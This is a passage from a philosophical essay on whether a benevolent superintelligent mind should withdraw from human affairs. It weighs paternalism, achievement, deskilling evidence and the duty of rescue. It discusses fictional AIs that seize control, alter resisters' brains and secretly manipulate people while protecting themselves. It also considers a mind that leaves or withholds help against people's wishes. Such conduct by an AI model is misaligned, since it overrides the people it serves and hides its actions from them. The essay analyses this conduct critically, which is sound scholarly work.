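2. This judgement denies that the person has equal moral status, or else diminishes the person's moral status.
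3. It is wrong to do either.
4. So paternalism is presumptively wrong.

When a greater mind judges that people choose worse than it does, it is right. Conly doesn't think an accurate assessment can degrade anyone, since it isn't insulting to treat a Boston terrier as an animal or to assume that the average person can't do quantum mechanics. Turner rejects the inference from lesser ability to lesser moral status. People have equal moral status whatever their abilities, so someone can notice that a friend is hopeless with money without thinking that the friend matters less.

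Turner accepts that a negative judgement can lower a person's social status, meaning how other people regard them. He thinks this is one reason paternalism by a distant state can be less objectionable than paternalism by a friend. If a government bans cigarettes, nobody learns anything about a particular smoker, but if a friend puts a lock on your fridge, any visitor can guess why. A greater mind that tailored its interventions to each person would be more like the friend. It would make fewer mistakes than a general law, but more people would be subject to interventions that let others guess at their faults.

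So the complaint that paternalism insults people is weak when the judgement behind it is correct. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's version holds up better. In a passage that Hausman quotes, she objects to disrespect for people's ability to judge and act, but also to disrespect for the "propriety" of their control over what is legitimately theirs. The second objection doesn't depend on ability. If a grandmaster moves a beginner's bishop for her, he is probably right about the move, but it is her game and she is still entitled to be annoyed.

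Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, argues that competent adults have a right that no one else act solely or overridingly for their good without their authorisation. Most kindness is authorised in this sense. Romantic partners give each other wide leeway, and people who throw surprise parties assume that the guest of honour will be pleased. Groll doesn't claim that the right is absolute, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

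His right belongs only to competent people, so a parent may keep a ten-year-old away from a deafening concert. If competence is a threshold, such as being able to understand a decision well enough to answer for it, adults who meet it don't drop below it when a greater mind arrives, though that mind might think all humans are in the ten-year-old's position. Adults would lose the right only if competence were relative to the cleverest mind around, and then the less clever half of humanity would already have a weaker claim to run their own lives than the other half.

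### Conly's defence of coercion

Conly thinks autonomy is worth much less than most philosophers suppose. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions and limit how much people can borrow. Governments had tried education and higher prices, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing. She thinks most of them probably wished they didn't.

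Conly argues from cases where nearly everyone accepts interference. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, a bystander should grab his arm, even if the man has heard the warning and doesn't believe it. Conly finds no principled difference between him and a smoker who knows the facts but can't take them in properly. She would therefore interfere whenever doing so helps people more than it harms them, counting the psychological and social harms.

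She also points out that the law already restrains your neighbours for your sake. If it can burden them for your benefit, she asks, why can't it burden you for your own? She adapts a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a surgeon may cut off an unconscious patient's leg to save that patient's life, but may not cut off someone else's leg to do it. Thomson would still respect a conscious patient's refusal.

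Defenders of autonomy usually reply that people have a right to decide what happens to them. Conly reasonably answers that such a right needs an argument. Groll says that a full defence of his own version would have to explain where the right comes from. It might protect some important interest or follow from people's capacity to set their own goals. Without that explanation, a reader who doesn't already find the right compelling has little reason to accept it.

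Conly's case for paternalistic laws does not support rule by a greater mind. She bases it on "shared fallibility". The same person may plan sensibly at home and give in at the bakery counter, and she denies that any group of people is better than the rest at avoiding such errors. Laws let people in their better moments restrain themselves in their worse ones. An elected legislature makes these laws, and voters can change them. A greater mind would decide better than the people it ruled, and they would not have elected it.

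Her reasoning is harder to limit than she suggests, because she also writes that only costs and benefits determine whether paternalism is acceptable. By that test, a mind that made fewer mistakes than a legislature would have a strong claim to replace it. If she thinks the mind's lack of a democratic mandate would count against it however well it governed, then she believes something besides costs and benefits matters.

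### Williamson's humanoids

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor called Sledge makes a discovery that leads to a war and destroys his planet. To prevent a repeat, he builds robots called humanoids that exist to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. He also makes sure that nobody can misuse them, which means nobody can stop them either. They spread from planet to planet, offering their services for free.

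The humanoids soon take over every aspect of life in a small town where a man called Underhill sells ordinary robots. They forbid anything that might injure someone, and they operate on the brains of people who resist. Sledge tries to destroy their headquarters from a distance and fails. After they operate on him, he is cheerful and doesn't remember opposing them. At the end Underhill sits with folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

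The story is frightening, but it doesn't show that a greater mind should leave people alone, because the humanoids have a poor idea of what is good for people, caring about little besides safety and contentment. Mill's argument from judgement therefore works against them. A wiser mind would know that climbing a mountain can be worth the risk, and would stop only the climbers for whom it wasn't. Most of the horror would disappear, though everyone would still need the mind's permission to climb. Unlike Mill's argument, the objections of Shiffrin and Groll apply to this wiser mind too.

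Conly could condemn the humanoids too, because she wants to help people reach the goals they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak paternalists, who correct only the means people choose, from strong ones, who also override goals they consider mistaken. The humanoids go further than either, because their operation on Sledge gives him new goals.

Sledge's happiness also undermines a common defence of paternalism, that people will be grateful afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want governments to steer people's choices without forcing them, aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase Hausman quotes. That standard is sensible for a pension scheme but useless when the helper can operate on the people doing the judging.

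### Help that people ask for

None of these objections applies to a doctor whose patient has asked for treatment. Dworkin thinks that any sensible view must distinguish the good we do to people at their request, or with their consent, from the good we force on them. An argument for departure that starts from paternalism therefore has a gap:

1. It is wrong to impose help on competent adults for their own good.
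2. A greater mind that runs people's lives imposes help on them.
3. So a greater mind should not run people's lives.
4. So a greater mind should leave.

The last step doesn't follow, because the mind could stay and help only those who ask. The argument needs the further premise that help on this scale always becomes control, even if people asked for it.

Williamson's story supports the premise less than it seems to. The humanoids begin by offering a free service, but they would have taken control even if nobody had accepted it. Their maker built them to guard people from harm whether or not anyone wanted guarding, and left people no way to dismiss them.

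"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), provides a better test. Four great computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, but they can only give advice, not enforce it. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small failures, including overproduction of steel and trouble at a Spanish mercury mine. He suspects that a group called the Society for Humanity is ignoring the Machines' advice in order to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the group.

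The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley that nobody can disobey the Machines in any way that matters, because they adjust their next answers to allow for each act of disobedience. To get 100,000 tonnes of steel from a mill whose manager it expected to exceed every order by a quarter, a Machine could order 80,000. Calvin thinks the Machines themselves caused the failures so that members of the Society would lose their positions. The Machines conceal this because people might be unhappy, and their pride hurt, if they knew they had lost control of their future. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

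The Machines are paternalistic in keeping people ignorant for their own good, but not in their treatment of the Society, which is meant to protect everyone else. The story also shows how an adviser with no power to enforce its advice could govern the world. But the Machines have a reason to govern, because Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, and Calvin believes the Machines apply this to humanity as a whole. An adviser without such a duty wouldn't need to remove its opponents.

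A greater mind might still control people without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Doctors can't be sure how a particular patient will respond, but a greater mind might know that a certain woman would accept the operation with one wording and refuse it with the other. Since it has to use some wording, it would be deciding for her. It could pick the wording by tossing a coin, so that nobody was steering her, but her choice would then depend on the coin.

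People may also lose the ability to refuse. A patient can turn down the mind's treatment and go to a human doctor, but only while there are human doctors. If the medical schools have closed, the patient must either accept the mind's terms or go without medicine. This happens through individual students' reasonable decisions not to study medicine, without anyone imposing it.

These are good reasons to think that help often becomes control, but it doesn't always. People could keep the medical schools open, at some expense. And some help doesn't involve advice about what to choose. If the mind publishes the recipe for a vaccine, people can still decide whether to make the vaccine and whether to take it. A mind worried about control would have reason to stop telling the woman what to do about her operation, but not to take the recipe away.

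### Overruled by a departure

Suppose most people want the mind to stay, but it leaves because it thinks they will be better off without it. It has put its judgement about their good in place of their own. Whether its departure is paternalistic depends on whether a refusal to help can count as paternalism.

Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes in full, explicitly includes omissions. One person treats another paternalistically if the behaviour

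- aims to affect the other, or the other's sphere of legitimate agency, or to avoid doing so,
- substitutes the first person's judgement or agency for the other's,
- concerns the other's own interests or matters legitimately under the other's control, and
- rests on the first person's belief that their own judgement or agency is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior.

In Hausman's adaptation of one of her examples, Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary should work it out herself. Martha hasn't limited Mary's freedom, but she has decided what is good for Mary. Hausman says that politicians who cut unemployment insurance because they think it harms the unemployed are also paternalistic in this sense. A mind that stops curing people so that they will learn medicine is doing what Martha did, with much worse consequences for anyone who is ill.

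Dworkin's definition covers the departure less clearly. It includes omissions, but only those that interfere with liberty or autonomy. People who lose the mind's help may have no more claim to it than the child in his example had to the money. But their claim may be stronger, because they had been receiving the help, while the child had never received any of the money. If they closed their medical schools because the mind was treating everyone, its departure removes an option they had built their lives around. Dworkin also says that withholding information people have a right to is a clear case of interference. A mind that left with its knowledge of cancer would interfere with patients if they had a right to that knowledge.

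Groll tests the question on a smaller case. Fatima is losing her hearing but wants to go to a loud concert, and she can get there only in Rob's car. Rob hides his own keys to protect her hearing. Groll suspects that Feinberg would see no paternalism here, because Rob hasn't limited Fatima's liberty. Groll thinks that Rob wrongs her even though the keys are his, because her good is hers to look after and he has acted for it without caring whether she wants him to.

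A mind might say that it is leaving so that people can decide for themselves. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism*, argues that institutions are probably being paternalistic when they insist that people choose and the people would rather not. If someone has happily left her medical decisions to the mind for thirty years, and it leaves because making them herself would be good for her, she could fairly call its departure paternalistic too.

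Asimov later gave his Machines a departure of this kind in "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), reprinted in *The Complete Robot*. Keith Harriman, research director of the company that makes the robots, explains that the Machines solved the ecological problems threatening human society and then "phased themselves out". They had concluded that their continued existence would harm people by making them a crutch, and the First Law forbids harm. Harriman doesn't mention anyone voting on their departure or requesting it. He thinks the Machines were wrong, because their disappearance strengthened people's fear of robots, when robots could have worked as humanity's partners. His company would also sell more robots if people feared them less.

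In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin thinks the Machines protect themselves because losing them would be the worst thing for the economy. In the later story, the same law leads them to disappear. They changed their minds about what was good for people, but both times they made the decision themselves instead of leaving it to the people concerned. If governing in secret to spare people's pride was paternalistic, then by Shiffrin's standard so was leaving so that people would rely on themselves.

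If people want a greater mind to stay and it leaves only for their own good, its leaving is paternalistic. This is a problem for anyone who wants it to leave because paternalism is wrong. Mill's exception for slavery suggests one reply. People who ask a mind to run their lives permanently may be giving up all their later choices, and the mind could refuse in order to protect their future freedom. But refusing would still be paternalistic, even if justifiable, and the argument doesn't apply to people who only want a cure for malaria.

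The mind might instead leave for the sake of people who never wanted it there. In that case it isn't being paternalistic towards those who did, although it has still decided against them. Or it might not want to be anyone's master, just as someone who refuses to own a willing slave need not be thinking of the slave's welfare. Similarly, Groll allows that Rob may not be straightforwardly paternalistic if he mainly wants to avoid taking part in the damage to Fatima's hearing.

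Russell's disappearing machines could not use that excuse, because they would leave only for people's own good. On Shiffrin's definition, that is paternalism if people want them to stay. The machines could avoid overruling anyone by explaining why they thought they should go and leaving only if people agreed. If people refused, the machines would have to choose between what people wanted and what was best for people.

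## Achievement and skill: what people gain by having to act for themselves

A mind that leaves for people's own good must think that something in their lives will improve. Asimov's Machines left because they thought they had become a crutch, and Russell's would leave if people could not flourish beside them. In both cases the supposed benefit is that people will do things for themselves, including things the mind did better. The argument that this really is a benefit goes as follows:

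1. A good life needs achievement, and achievement needs something to be at stake.
2. A mind that can solve every problem leaves nothing at stake in what people do.
3. So people who live beside such a mind lack something that a good life needs.
4. If the mind leaves, something is again at stake in what people do.
5. So its departure restores something of value.

A flood may bring out courage and neighbourliness in a village, but nobody thinks we should flood villages. Similarly, the departure of greater minds could restore achievement and still leave people much worse off.

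In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes some product. A chemist who discovers a drug by knocking over a flask has achieved very little, even if the drug is excellent. Difficulty depends on how much effort a person has to make, so walking across a room can be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke. Bradford thinks difficulty is valuable because overcoming it exercises the will and reason. Climbing a mountain can therefore be a great achievement even if being at the top is worthless in itself.

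This makes the first premise harder to defend, because difficulty and stakes are different. A mountain is just as hard to climb when a helicopter could have flown you to the top. If Bradford is right, a greater mind doesn't prevent people from achieving things just by being able to do them more easily. It prevents achievement only if it makes things easy for people, or if they stop trying. The argument needs another reason to think stakes matter.

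### The Culture and its Minds

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, in his essay *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). Superintelligent machines called Minds run the Culture's great ships and main settlements. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health, don't need money and can get almost anything by asking. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless. It deals with this by interfering in the history of less advanced civilisations, for reasons it considers good.

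Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's people are missing something. Their games are very complicated, but the results have no lasting effect on the players' lives. If they want something, a Mind provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. He doesn't think good works make up for this, partly because the Minds could do them better and faster. He also thinks rescue can't give life lasting meaning, since the task is over once everyone is safe. He concludes that life in the Culture needs to change if it isn't worth living without good works.

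Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to help Aslan defeat the White Witch, but he had gathered an army before they arrived and didn't need them. The children would matter more in a story without him. Yudkowsky therefore objects to the Minds' existence, and would still object if they never meddled in anyone's life.

But the second premise depends greatly on whether a mind solves people's problems or is only able to. If it cures every patient, nothing depends on how well human doctors do their work. If it refuses to, patients die when their doctors make mistakes, so the doctors' work matters as much as it ever did. A doctor may find it humiliating that her work matters only because the mind allows it to, but she probably won't think about that in the middle of an operation. Much the same is true if the mind has left but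 could return. Even if it would come back to prevent a catastrophe, people would still have plenty of smaller disasters to prevent themselves.

Yudkowsky asks his readers whether they would prefer to live with the same technology, health, wealth and freedom but without any Minds. Many people would, but they wouldn't have that choice if a mind left, because in the fifty-year example much of the health and safety leaves with it. When Yudkowsky's imaginary critic objects that nobody can remove the Minds and keep everything else, he replies that the critic has admitted the Minds are a necessary evil. Perhaps they are, but that is a reason to look for another way of getting the benefits, not a reason to give them up.

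Yudkowsky was writing about what to build. He wanted the first superintelligence to lack consciousness, and existing people to have the chance to grow into Minds themselves at a pace that was good for them. A reader commented that at least one of six billion people would want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else just as a machine would have.

### Smallpox, games and scarves

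Nobody would bring back smallpox to give doctors a purpose. Eradicating it was one of the great human achievements, in large part because no one would have to treat it again. An oncologist who hoped cancer would remain incurable so that her work would stay meaningful would have misunderstood the purpose of that work.

A mind that leaves stops curing people but doesn't release a virus. This difference may affect whether leaving is wrong, but it doesn't help the argument from achievement, which is that it is good for people to need one another's efforts. If that were good enough to justify letting people fall ill, it should also be a strong reason to make them ill. It clearly isn't, so the purpose that doctors get from a disease must be worth far less than the lives lost to it.

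Often one person gains the achievement while another bears the risk. When a surgeon operates, the achievement is hers, but the patient might die and would rather have had a greater mind operate. The argument from achievement is therefore much stronger for mountaineering, where climbers risk their own lives, than for medicine.

People can also take on difficult tasks without anyone being in danger. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits imagined a Utopia where machines meet every need, and argued that people there would spend their lives playing games. Someone who liked carpentry could build houses as a sport, even though nobody needed them. If achievement requires only difficulty, these people could achieve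 as much as they wanted while the greater mind went on curing the sick. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people still play chess and care who the human champion is.

Suits had reservations about his Utopia. At the end of the book, his hero foresees that people will decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They will want their efforts to be necessary so much that they will deceive themselves into believing that houses built by hand are better than houses built by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago still need solving.

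Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest treatment of what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything that needs doing. In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines take over people's jobs, and people turn to hobbies, exercise and raising children. In deep redundancy, many of those activities lose their point too. People have no practical reason to go to the gym if a pill will make them just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into their heads. Parents may wonder whether to read to their children if a robot would do it better.

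Bostrom answers that several other good things would survive. People could still enjoy themselves, have rich and beautiful experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, including goals they can reach only through their own efforts. And some purposes depend on other people or on traditions. For example, if your grandmother wants a scarf that you knitted yourself, a machine can't make it for you.

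The scarf is a problem for the second premise, because something does depend on what you do. But this solution doesn't work for everything people care about. If a greater mind decided the defence budget, citizens could still debate it for the sake of the exercise, but they wouldn't be governing themselves. So if people gain something from the departure of greater minds that games can't give them, they are more likely to gain it in politics than in carpentry.

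### Mathematics after the answers

Mathematicians have already had to consider what solving a problem is for. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down even if the flow starts out smooth. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which mathematicians consider the hardest open questions in their subject, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026).

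Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

Whether mathematicians could solve a famous problem used to show how well they understood some part of their subject. A solution took new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to build their skills. A machine that produces the answer directly skips all this. The medallists fear that if no mathematicians are willing to take up and develop the machine's ideas, people will stop passing understanding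 on to one another.

In *After Math* (2026), De Toffoli and Duede explain how people can get an answer without understanding it. A logical proof is one that a computer can check step by step, and OpenAI provided one in Lean, a language designed for this. An intelligible proof lets mathematicians see why the result is true and use the ideas elsewhere. People could hardly ever write a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas, so the two usually came together, but an AI can produce a logical proof that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede agree that a game of Go can be an achievement even for the loser. But they don't think mathematicians should simply "keep playing", as chess players did, because mathematics also involves teaching and finding new concepts and questions, as well as competing to solve problems.

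The mathematician Henry Cohn gives a more practical reason to care about understanding. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so nobody can neatly separate useful answers from the reasons behind them. This is a serious problem for people who rely on a machine that only answers the questions they ask, but less of a problem if the machine is a greater mind that can tell them which question they should have asked.

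Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees with much of the statement but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had proved that case more than two hundred years earlier. He got nowhere with the theorem, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The first five cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. With *n*th powers, the process always ends in a row of the same number, *n*! (*n* factorial, which is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes). When he studied the subject later, he understood it much better because he had found this pattern himself.

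The story supports the medallists' view that people learn from working on problems, even when they fail. It also shows that the problem doesn't have to be unsolved. Euler's proof didn't stop the young Gowers from learning, though it may have helped that he hadn't heard of it. Similarly, if a greater mind solved every problem in mathematics but didn't share the answers, people might still learn from working on them.

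Gowers refused to sign mainly because the statement treats understanding as the goal and solving problems as the means. He thinks this misdescribes many mathematicians, including himself, and that some see understanding mainly as a way to solve problems. These people stand to lose the most, because they can study a machine's proof to understand a theorem but can no longer be the first to prove it. Gowers has had a similar disappointment. His group at Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people do it, and language models managed it without the group's insights. He still thinks it would be valuable to know how people prove theorems.

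Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains less sympathetic replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that finding a ship's longitude was once a major scientific challenge, and nobody regrets being able to do it with GPS. He calls understanding a luxury, in some sense. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, thinks understanding is what matters, but notes that mathematicians built a system that rewards producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what the system rewards.

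The longitude example is persuasive because sailors were drowning. Few people suffer while a problem in pure mathematics stays open, so letting people solve it themselves could easily be worth more than having the answer sooner. The argument from achievement is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for medicine. Even so, the medallists think AI could improve and speed up real mathematical study, depending on what the people in control of it decide, and they don't ask for it to go away. A greater mind that agreed with them could stay, say nothing about the great open problems, and give a hint to anyone who asked.

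### Shoelaces

Everything so far assumes that people will be able to act for themselves once they have to. Russell's worry about enfeeblement is that they may have lost the ability. He explained it in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. By his estimate, people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so who have ever lived, because civilisation would otherwise have fallen apart. Grades, praise and Nobel prizes encourage people to learn, but Russell thinks these customs exist mostly because learning is necessary, and could decay very quickly once it isn't. He also mentions that children who survive without human care grow up unable to speak, let alone do physics. That is weak evidence about scientific curiosity, since such children have missed almost everything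 else as well.

Russell thinks a well-designed machine would take this into account, because people don't want to become feeble, and would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying their child's shoelaces. But those parents are still around, so the comparison supports a mind that stays and withholds some of its help, which is a much smaller step than disappearing. The comparison also understates the harm of withholding help. The child will soon tie her shoelaces as well as her parents do, whereas human doctors will never be as good as the mind was, and some of their patients will die as a result. An adult who never asked to be taught could also call the refusal paternalistic, by Shiffrin's definition.

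People could become feeble even if nobody made a foolish decision. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do. Each time someone lets it decide, the result is better, but people who do this for long enough lose the ability to make decisions, think critically and even care for one another. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. Here, though, the guardian's help would be part of the reason they couldn't manage. He argues that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy. That is hard to accept for small losses, since bus passengers happily let the driver choose the route, but it is more plausible if people can no longer run their own lives at all.

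In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that personal autonomy requires certain abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. The departure of greater minds affects each of these conditions differently. Raz illustrates what an adequate range of options means by describing two people who lack one. A man has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. A woman lives on a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so she can think only about staying alive.

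The argument from achievement assumes that people who live beside a greater mind are like the man in the pit. That is more or less true under Williamson's humanoids, but in the fifty-year example people choose their own work, partners and religion. When that mind leaves, people gain independence, and some also gain options, such as a career in diplomacy that matters. Others, such as a man with untreated tuberculosis, become more like the hunted woman, with a great deal at stake every day and little choice about how to spend it.

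Raz also points out that many options exist only where a society has the right practices. Nobody can become a doctor where there is no medical profession. If the medical schools closed thirty years before the mind left, people can't choose a medical career until somebody rebuilds the profession.

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who have relied on a machine for too long to manage without it. They live underground in separate, identical rooms, where the worldwide Machine provides their food, air and music, and they spend their time giving and listening to lectures. The authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow too strong. A man called Kuno trains by walking up and down outside his room until he is fit enough to climb to the surface. Later, when the Machine begins to break down, the music develops strange noises and the bathwater smells, and people complain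 for a while and then get used to it. The apparatus that repairs the Machine needs repair too, and no one alive understands the whole system. When the Machine stops, the people underground die, including Kuno, but he has seen people living on the surface and believes they will carry on.

Russell admires the story as a picture of life without purpose, which he considers a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change. The ending is also relevant to the argument's fourth premise, because when the Machine stops, everything is at stake for people who can do nothing about it. Stakes help make achievement possible only if people have some chance of succeeding. A benevolent mind would foresee this problem, unlike Forster's Machine, which wears out.

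### What happens when the help stops

Studies of people who lose a machine's help cover months rather than decades, and the machines are far less capable than a greater mind. The best-known one in medicine is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

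*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the system on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The study compared roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while the doctors got used to it.

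| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

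Hurry or a change in the patients could also explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors miss more adenomas, whether or not they have used AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. She also suspects that the patients differed in ways the adjustments didn't capture. The rate with the AI on was also lower than the original rate, though not significantly, as one might expect from either cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

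The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with AI systems. So it is still uncertain whether the Polish doctors lost any skill. They also worked without the AI only on some days, knowing that it would be back.

The evidence about pupils is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four ninety-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest used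 GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than pupils with no AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. When all the pupils then took a test without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the pupils who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them. Bastani and colleagues think the pupils with GPT Base had used it as a crutch.

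These pupils had never learned the skill in the first place, so they are a better comparison than the Polish doctors for most people under fifty in the fifty-year example, who have never had to manage without the mind. But the experiment covered only part of a term's work at one school, and the AI it used is now several years old. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a later paper from April 2026, suggests that the problem hasn't gone away.

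Help doesn't always have this effect. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors or no hints while they worked on algebra and statistics. Those given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those given none.

People who want the mind to leave can use this evidence to argue that its help will make people less capable, so the sooner it goes the better. Those who want it to stay can use the same evidence to reply that its departure would expose people to the full effects of that loss all at once. If the Polish figures do reflect lost skill, then for every hundred patients examined without the AI, doctors found no adenoma in six more than they would have before it arrived, and the doctors' chance to improve does not help those patients.

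The case for leaving also depends on how well people recover once the help has gone for good, which neither study measured. Experienced doctors might regain their old standard within weeks. People who never learned would need teachers, and after fifty years the only good teacher might be the mind itself. Long before it planned to leave, it could start giving people hints instead of answers, as GPT Tutor did. If this made people capable while the mind was still there, enfeeblement would no longer be a reason for it to go.

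## Preventable suffering: the case that leaving is wrong

Teaching people with hints would protect their skills, but some would die of illness while others were still learning. Most people believe in a duty of rescue, a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. If a greater mind has this duty, leaving may be wrong, however much it would benefit the survivors.

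### The child in the pond

The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, gave the best-known argument for such a duty. He was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million Bengalis into refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million to help them, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million. Applied to a greater mind, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

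1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it.
3. By continuing to help, a greater mind can prevent a vast amount of such suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. So it ought to continue to help.

Singer supports the second premise with an example. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, because muddy clothes don't matter compared with the child's death. He also believes a stronger principle, that people ought to prevent bad things unless doing so means sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, but he needs only the weaker one for his argument about Bengal.

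Singer doesn't think it matters how far away the child is. A mind that had moved to another star would have the same duty as a mind in orbit, as long as its help could still arrive in time. He also doesn't think it matters how many others could help. If several adults are standing around the pond doing nothing, you still have to go in. So a greater mind couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that rich countries could save many of the same children. Singer does accept that if others are going to help, there is less left to do.

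T. M. Scanlon defends a weaker duty in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A drowning man could reasonably reject a principle that let a passer-by ignore him to keep her shoes dry, but she couldn't reasonably object to having to help him. Scanlon concludes that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would be enough. He also counts what people have given up in earlier rescues, so that their total sacrifice is limited. A mind that could cure leukaemia as easily as a person can throw a rope would violate even this principle if it let a child die of the disease.

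### The cost of helping

Critics usually object that Singer asks too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes a similar objection to the theory that the right act is always the one with the best results. According to that theory, you must give up your life if that would save two others, and you may never simply relax. Singer accepts something almost as severe. He thinks that, as things are, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, and that if this seems extreme, our ordinary standards are at fault.

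Theron Pummer's theory explains why most people feel they may do less. According to a review of his book *The Rules of Rescue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he distinguishes requiring reasons, which help to make an act a duty, from permitting reasons, which only help to make it permissible. You have a requiring reason to save a stranger's life, but if you would lose your legs in the attempt, you have a permitting reason not to try. Sacrifices also add up over a lifetime, so someone who has already given up a great deal for strangers has a stronger permission to stop.

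A greater mind has hardly any permission of this kind. If it needs a millionth of its attention to look after everyone on Earth, after a million years it will have given up the equivalent of one year. A doctor who leaves a village to study volcanoes can no longer treat the villagers, but the mind could do both at once. It would have a better excuse if its projects were too far away for it to help from there and it couldn't leave any part of itself behind. Even then, it might have special duties to its makers or to people who had come to depend on it.

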